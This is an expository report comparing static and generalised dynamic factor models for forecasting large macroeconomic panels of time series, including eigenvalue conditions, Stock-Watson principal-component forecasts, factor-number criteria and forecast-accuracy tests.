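# Static versus dynamic factor models for forecasting large panels of time series: when does the dynamic approach win?

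## Large panels, common movement and how forecasts are scored

A factor model attributes the movement that many variables share to a few unobserved influences, called factors, and treats the rest of each variable's movement as specific to that variable. Economists mostly apply factor models to panels, which are sets of dozens or hundreds of time series (output, prices, employment, interest rates, share returns) covering the same months or quarters. Central banks use them for forecasting because a handful of factors can replace a hundred predictors.

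This report compares two versions of the factor model. In the static approximate factor model (the static model), the factors act on every series in the same period. In the generalised dynamic factor model (GDFM, or the dynamic model), a common shock may reach one series immediately and another half a year later, and every series has its own pattern of delays. The dynamic model is more general, but it has not always forecast better. In *The Dynamic, the Static, and the Weak Factor Models*, Barigozzi and Hallin (2024) argue for the dynamic model on theoretical grounds but concede that the static one remains by far the more popular in applied work.

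### Too many predictors, too few months

*Dynamic Factor Model with infinite-dimensional factor space* (Forni, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2018) forecasts US industrial production six months ahead using 115 monthly macroeconomic and financial series, with each model estimated on the latest ten years of data (120 months). The obvious method is a least-squares regression of production six months later on this month's values of all 115 series. This requires estimating 116 coefficients, including the constant, but 120 months contain only 114 pairs of months six months apart. With more unknowns than equations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past data perfectly, and the data cannot be used to choose among them. For forecasts one month ahead, there are 119 pairs and a unique solution, but with only three more observations than coefficients, the regression will mostly fit chance variation.

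A joint model of the whole panel has even more parameters to estimate. The standard choice is the vector autoregression, in which every series depends on last month's values of every series. Barigozzi and Hallin (2023), in *Dynamic Factor Models*, count $n(3n+1)/2$ parameters for $n$ series, which is 610 when $n$ is 20 and 15,050 when $n$ is 100. Longer histories help only partly. FRED-MD, the public US panel on the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page, held 126 series and 807 months in mid-2026, according to the documentation of the software package macroforecast. A vector autoregression on it would need 23,877 parameters, and forecasters often discard the older decades because economic relations drift.

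Factor models avoid this problem by first compressing the predictors into a few factors. If five or six factors carry most of what the 115 series have in common, the forecasting regression needs only six or seven coefficients, and 114 pairs are plenty to estimate them.

### The vocabulary of time series

Write $x_{it}$ for the value of series $i$ in month $t$. Both models require stationary series. A series is stationary when its mean, its variance and the covariances between its values at different dates do not depend on the date. For a series with mean zero, the autocovariance at lag $k$,

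$$\gamma_k = E[x_t x_{t-k}],$$

is then the same number for every $t$. Raw economic data rarely qualify, since production and prices trend upwards. Forni and colleagues therefore took monthly changes in logarithms for most real variables, monthly changes in the yearly log change for prices and wages, and plain monthly changes for interest rates. They then standardised each series, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no series dominates merely because of its units.

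White noise is the simplest stationary series, with mean zero, constant variance, and $\gamma_k = 0$ for every $k \neq 0$. Its past values do not help a linear forecast of its future values, so econometricians use white noise to model shocks, meaning new information.

The lag operator $L$ shifts a series back by one period, $Lx_t = x_{t-1}$. A polynomial in $L$ is a filter, a recipe for weighting values from different dates:

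$$b(L)u_t = b_0u_t + b_1u_{t-1} + b_2u_{t-2} + \dots$$

If the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, a shock has its full effect at once, and the effect halves each month after that. The result is an autoregression (AR), $x_t = 0.5x_{t-1} + u_t$, in which a series depends on its own past plus a new shock. This filter is one-sided because it uses only present and past values. A centred three-month average also uses next month's value, so it is two-sided and can't be computed at the end of the sample, where forecasts are made, because that value does not exist yet.

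Now take all $n$ series together and stack them in a vector $\mathbf{x}_t$. Their covariance matrix $\Gamma_0 = E[\mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{x}_t']$ holds every variance and every covariance between two series in the same month. Its eigenvalues measure how far the series move together. An eigenvector $w$ of length one and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfy

$$\Gamma_0 w = \lambda w,$$

and $\lambda$ is the variance of the weighted sum $w'\mathbf{x}_t$. The weighted sum with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. No other weights of unit length give a sum with more variance. The second principal component has the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on down. For standardised series the eigenvalues add up to $n$, so one very large eigenvalue means that a single weighted sum accounts for much of the panel.

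$\Gamma_0$ has a blind spot, however: it records only what happens in the same month. Let one series be a shock, $x_{1t} = u_t$, with variance one, and let another be the same shock a month late, $x_{2t} = u_{t-1}$. Their covariance within a month is zero, both eigenvalues of $\Gamma_0$ equal one, and the two series look unrelated. To catch the link one needs the autocovariance matrices $\Gamma_k = E[\mathbf{x}_t\mathbf{x}_{t-k}']$ at other lags. The spectral density matrix gathers all of them into one object for each frequency $\theta$:

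$$\Sigma(\theta) = \sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\Gamma_k e^{-ik\theta}, \qquad -\pi < \theta \le \pi,$$

where the $i$ in the exponent is the imaginary unit. (Some authors divide by $2\pi$.) A frequency corresponds to a cycle of $2\pi/\theta$ months, so $\theta = \pi/6$ is the yearly cycle, and $\Sigma(\theta)$ gives the variances and covariances that belong to cycles of that length, whatever the delay between the series. In the two-series example its eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at every frequency. One shock drives everything, and the spectral density matrix reveals this where the covariance matrix does not.

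### Splitting each series in two, and why it takes many series

Every factor model writes each series as a sum of two unobserved parts,

$$x_{it} = \chi_{it} + \xi_{it}.$$

The common component $\chi_{it}$ comes from influences that affect the whole panel. The idiosyncratic component $\xi_{it}$ is what remains, such as the effect of a strike at a car maker or a change in one tax. Barigozzi and Hallin warn against dropping $\xi_{it}$ as though it were an error term, because it can make up most of a series' variance.

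How can anyone recover two numbers from their sum? The answer is averaging. Take a panel with one factor $F_t$ of variance one, in which every series has a loading (its coefficient on the factor) of 0.5:

$$x_{it} = 0.5F_t + \xi_{it}.$$

The common component then has variance 0.25. Suppose each idiosyncratic component has variance 0.75, three quarters of the total for its series, and is uncorrelated with the others. Averaging $n$ series leaves the common variance at 0.25 but reduces the idiosyncratic variance to $0.75/n$.

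| Number of series | Idiosyncratic variance in the average | Common share of the average's variance | Largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 77% | 3.25 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 97% | 25.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.00075 | 99.7% | 250.75 |

With 100 series, the plain average is almost exactly half the factor. The largest eigenvalue grows roughly in proportion to the number of series, while the others stay at 0.75. An influence is pervasive if its eigenvalue grows without bound as series are added, and both models assume a condition of this kind. Principal components improve on the plain average by using weights estimated from the data. If half the loadings were negative, a plain average would cancel the factor out, but the first principal component would give those series negative weights and keep it.

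Real idiosyncratic components are correlated. Steel output and car output, for example, share shocks that don't affect the rest of the economy. Suppose the panel consists of industries with five series each, and the idiosyncratic components within an industry have a correlation of 0.5. Data from a single industry can't separate the economy-wide factor from the industry's own, however long the history. Any two of its series have a covariance of 0.625, and a single factor with a loading of 0.79 and uncorrelated remainders would produce the same covariance matrix. Adding industries makes it possible to separate the two factors. The idiosyncratic variance in the average of 100 series is now 0.0225, three times its value when the components were uncorrelated but still small, and the largest eigenvalue of the idiosyncratic covariance matrix stays at 2.25 however many industries are added.

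In this sense, the split is identified only as $n$ grows. Econometricians call this a "blessing of dimensionality", because the large number of series that made the regression on all of them unworkable also makes the factors recoverable. Barigozzi and Hallin show that, in the classical model with uncorrelated remainders, more months of data on a fixed set of series pin down the loadings but never the value of the factor in a given month.

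### Scoring a forecast

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a method forecasts well, so forecasters score methods on data not used to estimate them. In a pseudo-real-time exercise, the researcher goes back to some past month, estimates the model on the data up to that month, forecasts the value $h$ months later ($h$ is the horizon), records the error, then moves forward one month and repeats. A rolling window keeps the estimation sample the same length by dropping the oldest month each time a new one is added. Forni and colleagues used data up to January 1985 to settle choices such as the number of factors. They then forecast with a 120-month window at horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months until August 2014, which makes 350 forecasts at the shortest horizon. For industrial production, they scored the average error in monthly growth over the horizon.

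The exercise is "pseudo" because statistical offices revise their figures. Rossi (2021) points out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that the December 2000 value of gross domestic product that a researcher retrieves a year later may differ from the one available at the time. Unless the researcher uses the original vintages, every method in the comparison uses cleaner data than a forecaster would have had.

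The usual summary of the errors $e_t$ is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), and comparisons usually report it relative to a benchmark:

$$\text{relative MSFE} = \frac{\text{MSFE of the method}}{\text{MSFE of the benchmark}}.$$

Unless stated otherwise, the benchmark is an AR model of the target series alone, so the relative MSFE measures how much the rest of the panel improves the forecast. A relative MSFE of 0.90 means that squared errors are 10 per cent smaller on average than the benchmark's, or that errors are about 5 per cent smaller in the original units. This gain is modest and could be due to chance.

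Hence the tests. Let $d_t$ be the squared error of method A minus that of method B in period $t$. The Diebold-Mariano test has as its null hypothesis that the two methods are equally accurate on average. Its statistic is the mean of $d_t$ divided by its standard error,

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{s.e.}(\bar d)}.$$

The standard error has to allow for correlation over time, since two successive six-month forecasts have five months in common.

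An average can hide a reversal. If A wins for ten years and B wins by as much for the next ten, $\bar d$ is zero and the test finds nothing. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, proposed a test whose null hypothesis is equal accuracy in every period. They average $d_t$ over a moving window of $m$ periods, scale the result, and plot it over time:

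$$G_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{window around } t} d_j,$$

with $\hat\sigma^2$ an estimate of the long-run variance of $d_t$. Two horizontal boundary lines mark the critical values, and the null hypothesis falls if the path crosses either of them anywhere.

Exchange rates show the difference between the tests. Rossi compared two monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar rate, one that assumes no change and one based on the gap between British and American interest rates. Their MSFEs were 0.0245 and 0.0249, a difference that was not significant in tests of average accuracy. The moving-window test showed that the interest-rate forecast was more accurate in the mid-1980s but later lost that advantage. A method's lead can grow or vanish even when every coefficient stays the same, because a useful predictor improves forecasts more in periods when it varies more.

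Unstable accuracy also distorts the Diebold-Mariano test. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2025) showed that when the expected value of $d_t$ changes over time, the test almost never rejects a true null hypothesis in large samples and can miss real differences. Failing to reject the null over a turbulent period is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

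### Two lines of descent

Factor models began in psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman explained the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests by a general ability that all the tests draw on. Each observation was a different person, so the model did not involve time. Later formal versions required the parts of the scores left unexplained by the common factor to be uncorrelated across tests.

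Economists had to relax both features, and at first did so separately. In 1977, John Geweke, and Thomas Sargent with Christopher Sims, introduced dynamics by replacing the fixed loadings with filters, so that one series could respond to a factor earlier than another. But they worked with a small, fixed number of series and still had to assume that the idiosyncratic components were uncorrelated across series and over time, an assumption that Barigozzi and Hallin call "terribly strong" for economic data.

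In 1983, Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild, who had financial markets in mind, instead let the number of series grow without limit. This meant they could allow mild correlation among the idiosyncratic components, for the reason explained in the industry example. However, their loadings were again simultaneous. The static model comes from their work, and Stock and Watson turned it into a forecasting method around 2000.

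In 2000, *The Generalized Dynamic Factor Model*, by Forni, Hallin and colleagues, combined the delayed loadings from the 1977 work with the many series and correlated remainders from the 1983 work.

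## The static model: how it splits a panel and makes a forecast

The static model explains a series in month $t$ by the values that $r$ factors take in that same month:

$$x_{it} = b_{i1}F_{1t} + b_{i2}F_{2t} + \dots + b_{ir}F_{rt} + \xi_{it}.$$

The loadings $b_{ij}$ differ from series to series but stay fixed over time. The sum of the factor terms is the static common component. By convention the factors have variance one and are uncorrelated, but this does not make them unique. If we replace two factors with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and adjust the loadings to match, nothing observable changes. The choice of factors doesn't affect the regression forecast, since every such choice gives the same common component and the same forecast.

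### A condition on eigenvalues, and why it is enough

Let $\lambda_1^{(n)} \ge \lambda_2^{(n)} \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the first $n$ series. A panel has $r$ static factors when

$$\lambda_r^{(n)} \to \infty \quad\text{while}\quad \lambda_{r+1}^{(n)} \text{ stays bounded}, \qquad n \to \infty.$$

In the earlier panel of industries with five series each, the largest eigenvalue is $0.25n + 2.25$, which is 4.75 for ten series and 27.25 for a hundred. The second largest stays at 2.25 however many industries are added, so $r$ is one.

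Barigozzi and Hallin prove that this condition, which concerns only the covariances of observable series, is equivalent to the whole static model, including its statements about unobserved factors and remainders. The proof that the model implies the condition is short. Under the model, the covariance matrix of the panel is the sum of a common part, which has $r$ diverging eigenvalues and the rest zero, and an idiosyncratic part with bounded eigenvalues. Adding the idiosyncratic part cannot lower any eigenvalue, so the $r$-th still diverges. The $(r+1)$-th cannot exceed the largest idiosyncratic eigenvalue, so it stays bounded.

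For the other direction, start from the gap between the eigenvalues. For any $n$, the first $r$ eigenvectors $w_j$ split the covariance matrix into

$$\Gamma_0 = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\lambda_j w_j w_j' + \text{a matrix whose eigenvalues are at most } \lambda_{r+1}.$$

This step appears in Chamberlain and Rothschild (1983). Their definition did not require the factors' eigenvalues to diverge, so it left the number of factors open. The remaining step is to show that the splits converge to a single split as the number of series grows.

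*The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models* (Gersing, Barigozzi and colleagues, 2026) describes what the static components converge to as series are added to the panel. It uses weighted sums of the series in month $t$ whose squared weights have a total that shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. The plain average is one example, because its $n$ weights of $1/n$ have squares that add up to $1/n$. The idiosyncratic components average out of these sums, leaving combinations of the factors. The static common component of a series is its best linear prediction from all of these combinations, and the idiosyncratic component is the prediction error.

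Gersing and colleagues therefore call the static split "a representation rather than just a statistical model". Any stationary panel with the eigenvalue gap has such a split, whatever process generated the data, and the split is unique. It exists even in an economy where shocks spread with long delays, though the static model will count some of the delayed movement as idiosyncratic. The remaining restriction is that $r$ is finite. No actual panel can show whether this holds, because the condition is about series nobody has collected.

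### How separate the two parts are

The equivalence result guarantees that factors and idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated in the same month, since a prediction error is uncorrelated with its predictors. It guarantees nothing about other months. Suppose the only factor is a white-noise shock $u_t$ and one series also responds to it a month late:

$$x_{1t} = 0.5u_t + 0.4u_{t-1} + \zeta_{1t},$$

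where $\zeta_{1t}$ has nothing to do with the shock. Because only one series loads $u_{t-1}$, last month's shock is not pervasive, and the static model assigns $0.4u_{t-1}$ to the idiosyncratic component. That component is uncorrelated with this month's factor but correlated with last month's.

According to Barigozzi and Hallin, authors in the static literature make different assumptions about whether such a series is admissible, often without pointing out the difference.

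Chamberlain and Rothschild, and later Gersing and colleagues, require zero correlation only within the same month. This condition follows from the representation without further assumptions, and it allows for the late-responding series.

Forni, Lippi and their co-authors (2009, 2024) require zero correlation at all leads and lags, which excludes the late responder. With this requirement, the static model restricts how the data arise instead of only representing them, and except in special cases it becomes an instance of the dynamic model.

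Doz, Giannone and Reichlin (2011) and Bai and Ng (2006) go further and assume that the two parts are independent, which also rules out relationships that correlation does not detect. For example, firm-specific surprises may become larger in a recession while remaining as likely to be good as bad. Their size then depends on the factor, even though their correlation with it is zero in every month.

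Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, had assumed only weak dependence:

$$E\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t\,\xi_{it}\right\|^2\right] \le M$$

for some constant $M$. In words, the sample covariance between a factor and a remainder must be no larger, on average, than chance would produce between two unrelated series. Bai and Ng's own example of what this permits is an idiosyncratic component whose size varies with the factors. The late responder also passes if the shocks are independent over time, because the condition involves only products from the same month. Weak dependence is what the proofs for principal components need, and Barigozzi and Hallin remark that Stock and Watson use it in theirs without listing it.

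A few authors avoid the question by treating the factors as fixed numbers. Barigozzi and Hallin object that this only hides the question, because the late responder's idiosyncratic component no longer has mean zero once the factors' whole history is given. Assuming a zero mean therefore reimposes the stronger condition.

For extracting factors the choice matters little, but it decides whether a forecaster can predict the two parts separately and simply add the results.

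### From principal components to a forecast

The standard way of forecasting with the static model (SW) goes back to two articles of 2002. Stock and Watson, in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, supplied the theory, and Stock and Watson, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, the large application. To forecast series $i$ at horizon $h$ from month $T$:

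1. Make every series stationary and standardise it, using data up to month $T$ only.
2. Compute the sample covariance matrix and its $r$ leading eigenvectors $\hat w_1, \dots, \hat w_r$. The estimated factors are the principal components $\hat F_{jt} = \hat w_j'\mathbf{x}_t$.
3. Regress $x_{i,t+h}$ on a constant, the estimated factors in month $t$ and the target's own value in month $t$, with earlier values of both as an option.
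4. Put the latest values into the fitted equation:

$$\hat x_{i,T+h} = \hat\mu + \sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\hat\alpha_j'\hat F_{T-j} + \sum_{j=0}^{p-1}\hat\beta_j x_{i,T-j}.$$

Step 2 uses principal components because no other $r$ factors and loadings give a smaller sum of squared residuals across the panel. Step 3 includes the target's own past values because its idiosyncratic component may be predictable, and the factors do not capture that component. With $p = 0$, the forecast uses only the factors.

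To forecast industrial production twelve months ahead from January 1970, Stock and Watson could use factors only up to January 1969 in the regression, because for later dates the next twelve months' growth was not yet known. They then applied the estimated coefficients to the January 1970 factors. Each horizon has its own regression, so the method doesn't require forecasts of the factors.

Stock and Watson proved that, as the numbers of series and months both grow, the estimated factors converge to the true ones (apart from their sign) and the forecast converges to the one a forecaster who knew the factors would make. The result holds whichever number grows faster. It also holds when the loadings have small, unrelated drifts, but not when a shift affects many series together. The theorem compares the forecast only with the best one from the static factors and the chosen lags, so it doesn't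 show whether the panel contains other useful information.

### Choosing the number of factors

Counting the large eigenvalues is an unreliable way to find $r$, because in a sample all the nonzero eigenvalues grow with the number of series, $n$. When $n$ exceeds the number of months, $T$, the sample covariance matrix of standardised data has fewer than $T$ nonzero eigenvalues, which sum to $n$. Their average therefore rises as series are added, even if the panel has no factors.

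Bai and Ng instead weigh fit against the number of factors. Let $V(k)$ be the average squared residual after removing $k$ principal components. One of their criteria picks the $k$ that minimises

$$IC_{p2}(k) = \ln V(k) + k\,\frac{n+T}{nT}\,\ln\min(n,T).$$

A superfluous factor always improves the fit a little, by an amount of order $1/\min(n,T)$, while a missing factor worsens it by an amount that does not vanish as $n$ and $T$ grow. The penalty for each added factor must therefore go to zero, but more slowly than $1/\min(n,T)$, so it depends on both dimensions. With 115 series and 120 months, an extra factor must cut the unexplained variance by about 8 per cent to be included. With 126 series and 780 months, 4 per cent is enough.

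Ordinary time-series criteria fail to select the right number of factors. In simulations with five true factors, 100 series and 60 months, Bai and Ng's criterion gave 4.94 factors on average, while the Akaike criterion, with its usual penalty of $2/T$, gave eight, the highest number allowed. Bai and Ng's criterion was also inaccurate in small panels. It gave 3.79 factors on average with 20 series and 100 months, and always gave the maximum of eight with only ten series.

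The size of the penalty is also somewhat arbitrary. Doubling it changes nothing in an infinitely large panel, but with 115 series and 120 months it raises the hurdle from 8 to 15 per cent. Alessi, Barigozzi and Capasso (2007), in *A Robust Criterion for Determining the Number of Static Factors*, therefore multiply the penalty by a constant and try many values of it, an approach Hallin and Liška had introduced for the dynamic model. The user looks for a range of constants over which the estimate stays stable as the panel grows from a subset of the series to all of them. In the simulations for the published version, *Improved penalization for determining the number of factors in approximate factor models* (2010), this gave more reliable answers, especially when the idiosyncratic components were large. The result can depend on the order in which series are added, so Barigozzi and Hallin recommend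 averaging over several random orders.

Other methods use the gap directly. Ahn and Horenstein (2013), in *Eigenvalue Ratio Test for the Number of Factors*, choose the $k$ that makes $\lambda_k/\lambda_{k+1}$ largest. In the industry panel with 100 series, the eigenvalues are 27.25, then nineteen of 2.25, then eighty of 0.375. The largest ratio is 12.1, after the first eigenvalue, so the method correctly gives one factor. With only 25 series, the eigenvalues are 8.5, then four of 2.25, then twenty of 0.375. The largest ratio is now 6, after the fifth, so the method gives five factors even if the eigenvalues are known exactly. Onatski (2010), in *Determining the number of factors from empirical distribution of eigenvalues*, counts the sample eigenvalues that stand apart from the cluster that the largest idiosyncratic eigenvalues form around a single point. This works even with substantial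 correlation among the remainders.

*Selection of the number of factors in presence of structural instability* reports that the estimated number of factors in standard macroeconomic and financial panels varies substantially between methods and over three decades, and attributes part of this variation to loadings that change over time. Barigozzi and Hallin obtained eight factors for FRED-MD with the standard criteria. When they added the 126 series in random order, all eight eigenvalues rose roughly linearly, though the last two or three rose slowly. This is consistent with eight pervasive factors but hardly proves they exist, because sample eigenvalues tend to rise as series are added whether or not the factors are pervasive.

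Choosing the wrong number of factors can make the forecast much worse. In simulations, Stock and Watson measured how close the feasible forecast comes to the one based on the true factors, with 1 for a perfect match. With 50 series, 25 months and two true factors, the forecast scored 0.90 using the right number but 0.28 using a lenient criterion that chose too many, because the regression had to estimate useless coefficients from few observations. With 100 series, 100 months and ten true factors, it scored 0.83 using the right number and 0.16 using a strict criterion that chose too few. These cases are extreme, and in most of the larger simulated panels, forecasts using the criteria did about as well as those using the true number.

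An omitted factor passes into the idiosyncratic component, where the target's own lags may capture some of it. Extracting extra components cannot recover every omitted factor because, as Gersing and colleagues point out, principal components miss influences whose eigenvalues stay bounded.

Bai and Ng note that a factor can be pervasive in the panel but useless for a particular target, so the best number of factors for a forecast need not be $r$. In their application, Stock and Watson therefore choose the number by applying the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra coefficient, to the forecasting regression.

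### What the method gained in 2002

That application covered eight US monthly series from 1970 to 1998, with up to 215 predictors. The table gives relative MSFEs for forecasts twelve months ahead. The competing model in the second column is a regression on leading indicators. Stock and Watson had chosen these indicators partly because they had performed well over the same decades, so the comparison is a demanding one.

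| Target | Leading indicators | Factors only | Factors and own past | Factors with lags and own past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Personal income | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Consumer prices | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
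| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.00 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Producer prices | 0.82 | 2.40 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The factors provided nearly all the predictive power in forecasts of real activity. When forecasting prices, using the factors without past inflation gave worse results than leaving the factors out, as one would expect if much of the predictable movement in prices is idiosyncratic.

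A few factors were enough. In the companion article, which used 149 predictors, the relative MSFE for industrial production was 0.94 with one factor, 0.62 with two, 0.55 with three and 0.56 with four. Most of the improvement came from the second factor, and the fourth did not help. For consumer prices, one factor plus the series' own past values reached 0.64, better than any specification in the table.

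These figures made SW the benchmark, but they are less precise than they look. The 0.57 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.27, so on its own it does not exclude a relative MSFE of one. Better evidence comes from a regression that combined the factor and autoregressive forecasts, in which the factor forecast had a weight of 0.76 with a standard error of 0.13. The data were also the revised figures of May 1999, not the original vintages.

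### Static models under a dynamic name

Stock and Watson called their framework an "approximate dynamic factor model", and the label still causes confusion. They began with factors $f_t$ that each series could load with up to $s$ lags:

$$x_{it} = b_{i0}f_t + b_{i1}f_{t-1} + \dots + b_{is}f_{t-s} + \xi_{it}.$$

The longer vector $F_t = (f_t, f_{t-1}, \dots, f_{t-s})$ contains the current factors and their lags. Every series depends only on the current value of $F_t$, so the model is static again. If one shock reaches many series immediately, many others a month late and many others two months late, the static model represents it with three factors. A static model can therefore accommodate delays of limited length, but this requires a larger $r$.

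Stock and Watson also added last month's value of each of the 149 predictors to the panel, doubling it to 298 series, to capture such lagged factors with principal components. The forecasts of real activity did not improve, and some were slightly worse.

The name has a second source in the state-space models that Doz, Giannone and Reichlin extended to large panels. These keep the static equation for $x_{it}$ and add a vector autoregression for the factors, in the simplest case

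$$F_t = AF_{t-1} + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is white noise. The forecast of the common component then comes from running the factors forward, $b_i'A^hF_T$, where SW would fit a new regression for each horizon. Many economists call this a dynamic factor model, and the factors do have dynamics. But the loadings are usually simultaneous, or extend over a few lags at most, so every series receives the factors' movement on essentially the same schedule. In the terms used here it is a static model with a forecasting equation for its factors. Stock and Watson considered this route and preferred direct regressions because the autoregression adds many parameters.

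No such rewriting works when delays have no fixed end and differ across series. Forni and colleagues give a simple case, in which one shock fades at a different rate $d_i$ in each series:

$$x_{it} = c_i\left(u_t + d_iu_{t-1} + d_i^2u_{t-2} + \dots\right) + \xi_{it}.$$

If $d_i$ takes only two values, two static factors reproduce the common component exactly. If it can take any value between −0.8 and 0.8, each new series brings a new pattern and no finite $r$ is enough. Stock and Watson acknowledged that their finite-lag assumption excludes such responses, and relied on forecasting performance to show how much this matters. It may matter little if all the fading rates are close together, because a single static factor then approximates the common component well enough that it could forecast better than the correct model in a short sample.

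## The dynamic model: shocks that reach series at different times

Economic series respond to the same event at different times. When borrowing costs rise, builders soon apply for fewer permits, but they lay off workers only as existing projects finish. The dynamic model therefore gives every series its own filter for each common shock:

$$x_{it} = \sum_{j=1}^{q} B_{ij}(L)\,u_{jt} + \xi_{it}.$$

The $q$ common shocks are white noise with variance one and are uncorrelated with each other. The weights in $B_{ij}(L)$ give the response of series $i$ to shock $j$ in the same month, one month later, two months later and so on. There may be infinitely many weights, but their squares must have a finite sum so that the variance of the series is finite. The sum of the filtered shocks is the dynamic common component.

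Suppose that half of the series in a panel respond to a single shock immediately and the other half respond a month late:

$$x_{it} = 0.5u_t + \xi_{it} \;\text{ (early series)}, \qquad x_{it} = 0.5u_{t-1} + \xi_{it} \;\text{ (late series)}.$$

Suppose the idiosyncratic components have variance 0.75 and are uncorrelated across series and over time. With 100 series, the covariance matrix has two large eigenvalues of 13.25, one for each half of the panel, because the two halves are uncorrelated within a month. The static model therefore needs two factors. The spectral density matrix has 99 eigenvalues of 0.75 and only one large eigenvalue, 25.75 at every frequency, because a single common shock drives both halves.

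### The condition on the eigenvalues

Let $\lambda_1^{(n)}(\theta) \ge \lambda_2^{(n)}(\theta) \ge \dots$ be the eigenvalues of the spectral density matrix of the first $n$ series at frequency $\theta$. A panel has $q$ common shocks when, at almost every frequency,

$$\lambda_q^{(n)}(\theta) \to \infty \quad\text{while}\quad \lambda_{q+1}^{(n)}(\theta) \text{ stays bounded}, \qquad n \to \infty.$$

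"Almost every" allows for exceptions at isolated frequencies. For example, if every series responds to the change in the shock through the common component $0.5(u_t - u_{t-1})$, the largest eigenvalue is $0.75 + 0.5n(1-\cos\theta)$. This grows with $n$ at every frequency except zero, so $q$ is still one.

The condition would fail if the exceptions filled an entire band of frequencies. Hallin and Lippi (2013), in *Factor Models in High-Dimensional Time Series*, give the example of a common component from which a filter has removed all cycles shorter than about six months. The component's past would predict its future without error, so it would contain no shocks. Hallin and Lippi consider such cases irrelevant to applied statistics.

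### Averages over series and over time

The condition involves only observable series, but Forni and Lippi (2001) proved in *The Generalized Dynamic Factor Model: Representation Theory* that it holds exactly when the dynamic model does. We can show that the model implies the condition by applying the argument for the static model at each frequency separately. This works because the two components are uncorrelated at all leads and lags, so their spectral density matrices add up to that of the panel.

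The other direction requires constructing the common component from the data, which Hallin and Lippi show how to do without using frequencies. They consider weighted sums across series and dates, past and future, with squared weights that add up to one. In the panel of early and late series, one such sum combines the early series in month $t$ with the late series in month $t+1$, giving each of the 100 values a weight of 0.1. The sum is $5u_t$ plus an idiosyncratic part with variance 0.75, so its variance is 25.75, the same as the largest eigenvalue of the spectral density matrix. If all the values came from the same month, no choice of weights could give a variance above 13.25.

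As the panel grows, the variance of the best sum increases without bound, but the variance of its idiosyncratic part stays at 0.75. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation therefore leaves only the shock in the limit. Hallin and Lippi call a variable common if it is the limit of standardised sums whose variance before standardisation goes to infinity. The dynamic common component of a series is its best linear prediction from all common variables, and the idiosyncratic component is the prediction error.

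Moving every date in a common variable forward or back by a month gives another common variable, so the set of predictors is the same in every month and contains the common components of all series at all dates. A prediction error is uncorrelated with its predictors, so the common and idiosyncratic components are uncorrelated at all leads and lags. In the static split, the predictors are averages of the series in month $t$ alone, so the correlation is guaranteed to be zero only within the month.

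In the earlier example of the late responder, the static model counts the series' response to last month's shock, $0.4u_{t-1}$, as idiosyncratic. The dynamic model assigns that response to the common component, because averaging last month's values of the other series reveals $u_{t-1}$.

Every stationary panel has exactly one split of this kind. The restrictive assumption is that $q$ is finite, just as the static split assumes that $r$ is finite. Hallin and Lippi construct a panel that violates it by dividing the series into infinitely many groups, each infinitely large, and giving each group its own shock. Each shock is pervasive because the group it affects grows without bound. They do not consider excluding this case a real loss, because letting $n$ go to infinity only serves to approximate the panel at hand, and shocks that first appear in uncollected series cannot improve that approximation.

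Forni and Lippi's original theorem allowed the filters to use future shocks. Hallin and Lippi showed that present and past shocks are enough if $q$ is finite and the common component is not perfectly predictable. A forecaster who knew the shocks up to now could therefore use them to forecast the common component. Recovering those shocks is harder, because the sum in the example used the late series' values from month $t+1$.

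### How many static factors one shock can require

The panel of early and late series has one shock but two static factors, $u_t$ and $u_{t-1}$. Stock and Watson count lags as additional static factors, which is known as stacking. In general, one shock with a separate, pervasive effect at each lag from 0 to $p$ produces $r = p+1$ static factors. With $q$ such shocks, $r = q(p+1)$, so three shocks whose effects last six months beyond the first month require 21 static factors. If only a few series respond at some lag, that lag is not pervasive and $r$ is smaller.

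Stacked factors contain less new information than their number suggests. In the two-factor example, the second factor is always last month's value of the first. Hallin and Lippi write the general case as a vector autoregression in which $q$ shocks drive $r$ factors:

$$F_t = A_1F_{t-1} + \dots + A_mF_{t-m} + Ru_t,$$

where $R$ has $r$ rows and $q$ columns. Each month brings only $q$ new pieces of information, and the past determines the rest of $F_t$.

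| How the common shocks reach the series | $q$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| One shock, all series in the same month | 1 | 1 |
| One shock, with separate pervasive effects at lags 0 to $p$ | 1 | $p+1$ |
| One shock, fading at one of two rates | 1 | 2 |
| One shock, fading at any rate between −0.8 and 0.8 | 1 | infinite |
| One shock, reaching series $i$ after $i-1$ months | 1 | 0 |

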